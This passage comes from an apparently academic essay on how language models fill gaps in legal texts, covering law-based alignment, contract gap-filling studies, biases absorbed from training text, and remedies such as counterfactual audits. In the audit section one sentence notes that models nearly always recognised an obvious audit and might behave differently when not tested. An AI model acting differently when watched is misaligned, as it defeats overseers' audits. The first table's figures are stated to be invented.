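A better test would vary the situation and the doctrine separately. Researchers could start with Llewellyn's buyers and collect sales cases in which the market price had either fallen or stayed steady. In half of each group, the parties would argue about the rule on unstated objections, and in the other half about late delivery. The researchers would cut off each case's text after the facts, record the model's internal activity, and measure how similar that activity was for each pair of cases. The averages below are invented.

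| What the two cases share | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Neither doctrine nor situation | 0.50 |
| Doctrine only | 0.71 |
| Situation only | 0.62 |

Here, sharing a doctrine raises the similarity by 0.21 and sharing a situation raises it by 0.12. The model groups cases mainly by doctrine but has also learned something about the situation. The 0.12 only has to be reliably above zero to support the view that models absorb situation types.

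The researchers would have to check that the model was not just matching words. Cases can describe a falling market in different ways, so one might report that the price of hops had halved, and another that the buyer had found a cheaper supplier. If a keyword search grouped the cases equally well, the researchers would learn little about the model. They could also train a simple classifier to recognise a falling market from the model's activity as it reads the cases about objections, then test it on the cases about late delivery.

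A model can represent the type of situation in a case without using that representation to predict the outcome. To test whether it does use it, the researchers could alter the model's activity in a falling-market case to resemble its activity in a steady-market case. If the model has learned the pattern Llewellyn described, it should then assign a lower probability to a ruling against the buyer.

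A model might have learned this pattern from Llewellyn's published analysis. A pattern that no commentator has named would be a harder test, and researchers could look for one as Oliphant did, by sorting conflicting decisions by their facts. They could then compare Mistral 7B with SaulLM-7B-Base, the version with extra legal training. If only SaulLM-7B-Base grouped the cases by situation, the added legal text would be the likely source.

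## What an AI is told to do when it is told to follow legal texts

A model's habits of grouping and weighing cases matter most when the text it has to follow doesn't settle what to do. An instruction to obey the law seems to leave the choice of rules to legislatures and courts. One argument holds that it also gives part of that choice to whoever assembled the model's training text:

1. Legal text leaves some cases open.
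2. In an open case, a model has to fill the gap with dispositions it has learned.
3. It learned those dispositions from its training text.
4. So whoever chose that text chose part of what the model will do.

If the argument is right, a developer who tells a model to follow the law is also telling it, perhaps unknowingly, to follow leanings it picked up in training from court opinions, newspapers and forums.

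### A loose handrail

Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to manage repairs and tells it to follow the law, which requires reasonable care to keep the stairs safe. On Friday evening a tenant reports a loose handrail. A carpenter would charge $900 to come that night or $200 to come on Monday. The local housing code sets no deadline for the repair.

Under Learned Hand's formula, a landlord who waits until Monday to make a repair is negligent if the $700 saved is less than the expected loss from an accident. The AI system estimates a 0.5 percent chance that someone will fall over the weekend. If a fall would cost $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages, the expected loss is $500 and the landlord may wait. If the victim's pain counts for another $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and waiting is negligent. Neither the formula nor the phrase "reasonable care" specifies how much money to assign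 to pain. The system must also decide how much it matters that most landlords would wait.

Suppose the system's training text discusses delays in repairing handrails in two places. Court opinions treat 80 percent of them as careless, because the cases that reach a judge usually involve a fall. Landlords' forum posts treat only 30 percent as careless. If the system averaged the two sources with equal weight, its figure would be 55 percent, so it would call the delay careless and send for the carpenter. If the developer had filtered out enough opinions to reduce their weight to a fifth, the figure would be 40 percent and the system would wait. Real models don't average their sources this neatly, but the example shows how a developer could unintentionally change the outcome without changing the law or the instruction.

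An extra-legal factor could enter the same way. It makes no legal difference whether the tenant who reported the handrail is behind on the rent. But if judges have been less sympathetic to tenants who owe rent, and their opinions mention the debt, the system may be more willing to wait.

### What law-based alignment assumes about training text

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should design AI systems to comply with legal rules and to use legal methods of interpretation when the rules are unclear. Its main reason is legitimacy, since legislatures and courts in a democracy make law through public procedures, while companies write most of the documents that now guide AI behaviour. The paper treats legal compliance as a minimum and says developers should add other safeguards.

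Pretraining datasets already contain a great deal of case law and legislation. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could add more opinions, briefs and compliance manuals, or repeat those already in the data, partly to help models reason better about rules. However, briefs contain appeals to sympathy as well as doctrine, so adding more of them would add both.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data to precedent, since a model extends patterns from its data to a new prompt much as a judge extends patterns from earlier cases to a new dispute. When precedent supports several answers, a judge chooses among them by considering justice or policy, and alignment training is meant to give models principles for the same purpose. The comparison fails in one respect, because courts rank their precedents and an overruled case loses its authority, while pretraining rewards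 a model for predicting an overruled opinion just as much as a current one.

In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay proposed using the data generated by lawmaking, legal interpretation and contract drafting to help specify human goals that are too vague to write down as rules. The proposal relied on this data to convey values that no single rule states in full, but such data can also convey extra-legal factors, such as a judge's sympathy for widows.

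The appeal to legitimacy rests on a legislature having enacted the housing code. It is weakest in cases the code leaves open, where forum posts that no legislature voted on may determine what the system does on Friday night.

### Filling gaps in real contracts

The less a text reveals about a missing part, the more a model must rely on learned dispositions to fill it. Judges face the same problem when a contract omits a term. Many scholars have assumed that the rest of the contract then offers little help, and that judges therefore fall back on standard rules or their own views of policy. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested this assumption by hiding clauses that the parties to real contracts had agreed to.

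The researchers took three contracts from federal court files. In one, an agency had arranged a show for a rapper. The researchers removed a clause that let the agency keep its commission if the show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame. They then described a show that was cancelled after the rapper slipped and fell, and asked readers to choose among four answers about the commission. The other two contracts concerned a law firm whose client had settled without telling it, and a supplier that had made 110,000 extra bottles because of a buyer's forecast.

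The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models, each run 20 times. The researchers also gave the models rewritten contracts that favoured the other side, and prompts that gave only the contract's title.

| Reader and material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Members of the public, full contract | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, full contract | 59% |
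| Models, full contract | 88% |
| Models, title only | 68% |
| Models, contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models scored 63 points above chance with the contract and 43 points above chance with only the title. General expectations about such deals therefore account for about two-thirds of their success and the contract's text for about one-third, which matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate. The proportions differed greatly between contracts. Without the text, the models did no worse on the legal fee and the bottles, but they fell almost to chance on the artist's commission, apparently because that deal departed from the usual pattern.

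Three contracts are a small sample, so the researchers repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The models were right 87 percent of the time. Two of them had published training cutoffs, and both did just as well on the 112 contracts filed after those dates, so they had not simply memorised the missing clauses. Another model sorted the clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or market term. Accuracy was 94 percent for clauses that followed the usual term and 60 percent for clauses that reversed it. All six models failed on the same five contracts. One of these let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the licensor, contrary to the usual rule.

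The models therefore fill gaps with learned expectations, mostly of the usual deal for that kind of transaction. Llewellyn thought judges use situation types in much the same way, and the lawyers in the experiment behaved similarly. Most of the lawyers who got the question about the bottles wrong assumed that the buyer had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which is probably the industry norm, but these parties had agreed that forecasts counted too.

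But the experiment also suggests that gaps in legal text are often smaller than they look. The models got 60 percent of the reversed clauses right, while a reader who knew only the usual terms would get almost none, so the models must have used clues in the rest of the document.

Much of this may not carry over to the handrail. Each hidden clause had a correct answer because the parties had written one. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their method offers little insight into gaps that parties left because they disagreed, or into openly normative questions. Reasonable care is a normative standard, and no missing clause states what the landlord owes the tenants on Friday night.

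### The critics of model-based interpretation

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that models are not yet fit to interpret law for judges. They object that the results are unreliable because small changes to the prompt or settings can reverse an answer. They also doubt that a stable answer would measure the right thing. They imagine surveying people who eat breakfast cereal about how hot the surface of the sun is. Even a large, careful survey would measure only what those people believe.

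A model's inclination in the handrail case has the same weakness. It may accurately reflect how people write about delayed repairs without showing that the delay is reasonable. The hidden clauses partly address this objection for contracts, where the goal is to recover what two parties agreed, but an open legal standard offers nothing comparable to check the model's answer against.

The evidence on reliability also depends on how open the question is. Jonathan Choi, another critic, tested how much a model's judgments changed when he reworded five contested legal questions. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from his figures that GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3 percent of 2,000 rewordings for two questions, 2 to 9 percent for a third, and roughly 30 to 50 percent for the other two. In cases that close, the prompt's wording may affect the verdict more than any disposition the model learned,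 which counts against attributing the verdict in every open case to the corpus.

Some objections would remain even if models were consistent. Grimmelmann and colleagues note that a judge's opinion used to be evidence that someone had worked through the legal reasoning, whereas a model can produce an equally persuasive opinion without that work. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert call model outputs artificial intuition, in contrast to transparent evidence of what words mean. Hutcheson would not have objected to intuition itself, but he had to defend his hunches in opinions that the losing side could appeal.

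### Where the judgment goes

Some lawyers hope that models will apply the law without anyone's values affecting the result, as formalists long wanted. Coan and Surden (2025) reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that using a model can move value judgments to another person or an earlier stage of the process, but can't remove them. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment."

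GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were asked whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses, would stop the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's home uninvited. GPT-4o answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude 3 Opus answered yes, taking the amendment to cover any agent of the government. GPT-4o chose a literal reading and Claude 3 Opus chose one based on purpose, but neither presented its reading as a choice.

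In Coan and Surden's experiment, mentioned earlier, two models told to apply originalism would have overruled the precedents on abortion and affirmative action. Coan and Surden then repeated the abortion case with a longer description of originalism, according to which the original meaning is often unclear and judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. Both models upheld abortion rights. The short instruction had left part of "originalism" undefined, and the models had filled in the rest.

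Coan and Surden report broad agreement among scholars that the Constitution's original meaning allows affirmative action, yet both models ruled against it when told to decide as originalists. They suggest that the models may have learned from their training data to associate originalism with political conservatism. If so, the instruction to decide as originalists led the models to apply a policy leaning from their training text.

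This was a small demonstration with models from 2024, and both models reversed their answers in every case after reading standard counterarguments. A leaning this easy to reverse would matter less in a courtroom, where both sides argue, than in a repair system where nobody presents counterarguments.

### Other ways to fill a gap

A model's answer in an open case may also come from sources other than its training text. Coan and Surden point to the sample answers that developers use in post-training and to the hidden instructions that developers place before every conversation. Some assistants also remember a user's preferences, so a judge who often asks for originalist analysis might start to receive it without asking. Katz and Zamir's models switched almost completely between law and justice when the instructions changed. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one subject can shift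 answers on others.

Sample answers are also text that somebody chose, so the third step of the argument still holds if "training text" includes them. But the conclusion is then more about developers than judges. This is awkward for law-based alignment, because Kolt and colleagues turn to law partly because companies now write the specifications with little public input, but the companies' post-training may still determine the result in open cases.

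A model could also decline to fill the gap. Kolt and colleagues observe that agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask the person it works for what to do. The repair system could phone the landlord, or follow a standing instruction to choose the safer option whenever the law is unclear. Either approach would work only if the system recognised that the law did not settle the case. The models that answered the Third Amendment question gave no sign of recognising this.

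### How often there is a gap to fill

Legal text may determine most of what an AI system has to do. If the housing code required landlords to repair handrails within 24 hours, the system could read the rule in its prompt and call the carpenter, regardless of its training text. In the car accident case, GPT-5 was given the legal materials and chose the correct state all 200 times. An AI system that pays bills and books repairs will presumably meet few questions as open as those that reach appeal courts.

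A model may give a legal text too little weight even when the text is in its prompt. Arbel and Hoffman call models "excessively obstinate" when contracts are rewritten to favour the other side. In a further test on 145 contracts, they selected the disputes that models mostly got wrong from a description alone. Adding the contract raised accuracy on these yes-or-no questions from 26 to 49 percent. The models could use the text to correct their expectations, but often didn't use it enough.

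A formalist model would also bring few hidden factors to an open case. Most of the models that decided the war crimes appeal and the car accident case showed no response to sympathy. If such a model managed the landlord's repairs, it would probably draw doctrine and convention from its corpus, and the tenant's unpaid rent would make no difference. But a formalist model still needs some disposition when the rule does not settle a case. GPT-4o's literal reading of "soldier" looks more formalist than Claude's, but the text of the amendment required neither reading. The Chinese sentencing experiments also suggest that a model can stay within the legal maximum and still let irrelevant facts affect the sentence it chooses.

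The four-step argument therefore applies only to decisions that neither the supplied text nor the instructions settle. For those decisions, it implies that the developer's choices in post-training matter at least as much as the choice of legal corpus.

### Judgment or bias

Absorbed factors might do some good in these cases. Legislatures wrote most laws for people and expected them to be enforced only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. Such a car could comply strictly, but few people would want it to. When Elmer Palmer claimed the estate of the grandfather he had murdered, New York's highest court refused to apply the statute on wills literally. A model that had absorbed the same sense of what is intolerable could refuse to help a murderer inherit, even without a written rule against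 it.

The same process could pass on prejudice. A large legal corpus includes opinions by judges who enforced slavery and racial discrimination. Kolt and colleagues insist that a well-aligned system must refuse to comply with such laws, and they see an advantage in the fact that legislatures and courts keep the law up to date. A system that looks up the current statute will apply an amendment as soon as it takes effect. But the amendment doesn't remove the old opinions from the training text, and any leaning the model learned from them may persist until the developer retrains it.

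Such a leaning is more serious in a model than in a judge because a model can affect many more cases. A judge who is hard on tenants in arrears affects one courtroom, and another judge may lean the other way. Thousands of landlords might use the same repair system, and switching to a competitor might not help much because its model may have the same leaning. In the study of 119 contracts, the six models tended to make mistakes on the same contracts, with an average correlation of 0.54.

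People will also disagree about which absorbed factors are good judgment and which are bias. GPT-4o's errors in the car accident case all exempted the injured Beatrice Parker from the Kansas cap on damages. She might see this as the fairness that makes rules tolerable, while the legislators who enacted the cap would see a machine overriding their decision. Neither can dispute a factor that is left unstated, which is a good reason to prefer remedies that make such factors explicit.

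### Remedies

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers disclose more about their legal data and about the specifications and hidden instructions they use. Disclosure would help researchers trace a model's leaning to its source, but the landlord could not learn from a list of datasets what the system will do about the handrail. Developers could also rebalance the corpus, for instance by giving overruled opinions less weight, but they would have to decide what a balanced corpus contains. Coan and Surden note that nobody can call a view underrepresented without a baseline for how much representation it deserves, and in constitutional law any such baseline is a value judgment. Changing pretraining data may also cost far more than changing an instruction.

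A counterfactual audit tests the finished system, so it can detect a leaning whatever its source. Auditors could give the repair system the handrail report 1,000 times with the tenant's rent paid and 1,000 times with it overdue. If the system called the carpenter that night in 62 percent of the first set and 55 percent of the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But auditors find only the factors they think to vary. A system might also behave differently when nobody is testing it, since Vohra and Ravikiran's models almost always recognised an obvious audit.

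The landlord, or preferably a regulator, could give the system a written statement of the factors to weigh, telling it to count the victim's pain at a stated value and ignore unpaid rent. This would settle the calculation in the handrail case and give tenants something specific to object to. It is the most direct remedy when someone can foresee the gap. A list of factors without weights, like the French Civil Code's list for deciding where children should live, helps less because a model would have to find its own weights, as the judges do. Hutcheson would add that no reliable list exists for some close cases.

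**Contract clauses naming the model.** Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties could agree in advance which model will help fill gaps in their contract, and with what prompt. Neither side could then search for a favourable model after a dispute began. Both could also run the contract through the model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. If they were content with its answers, they would in effect make its learned expectations part of the deal. But one party might dislike an answer and keep quiet to avoid losing the deal, so a court could not treat every silence as agreement.

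Arbel and Hoffman think a contract clause that names a model without specifying a version should cover later versions too. A developer that retrained the model could then change how a court fills a gap in the contract. Naming a panel of models gives less protection than it seems to, because models share so many errors. In litigation, Arbel and Hoffman would require anyone who relies on a model's prediction to disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, so that the other side can run its own test.

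A clause also binds only the people who agreed to it. The landlord and the software company could name any model they liked, but a visitor who falls on the stairs would not have agreed to that choice.
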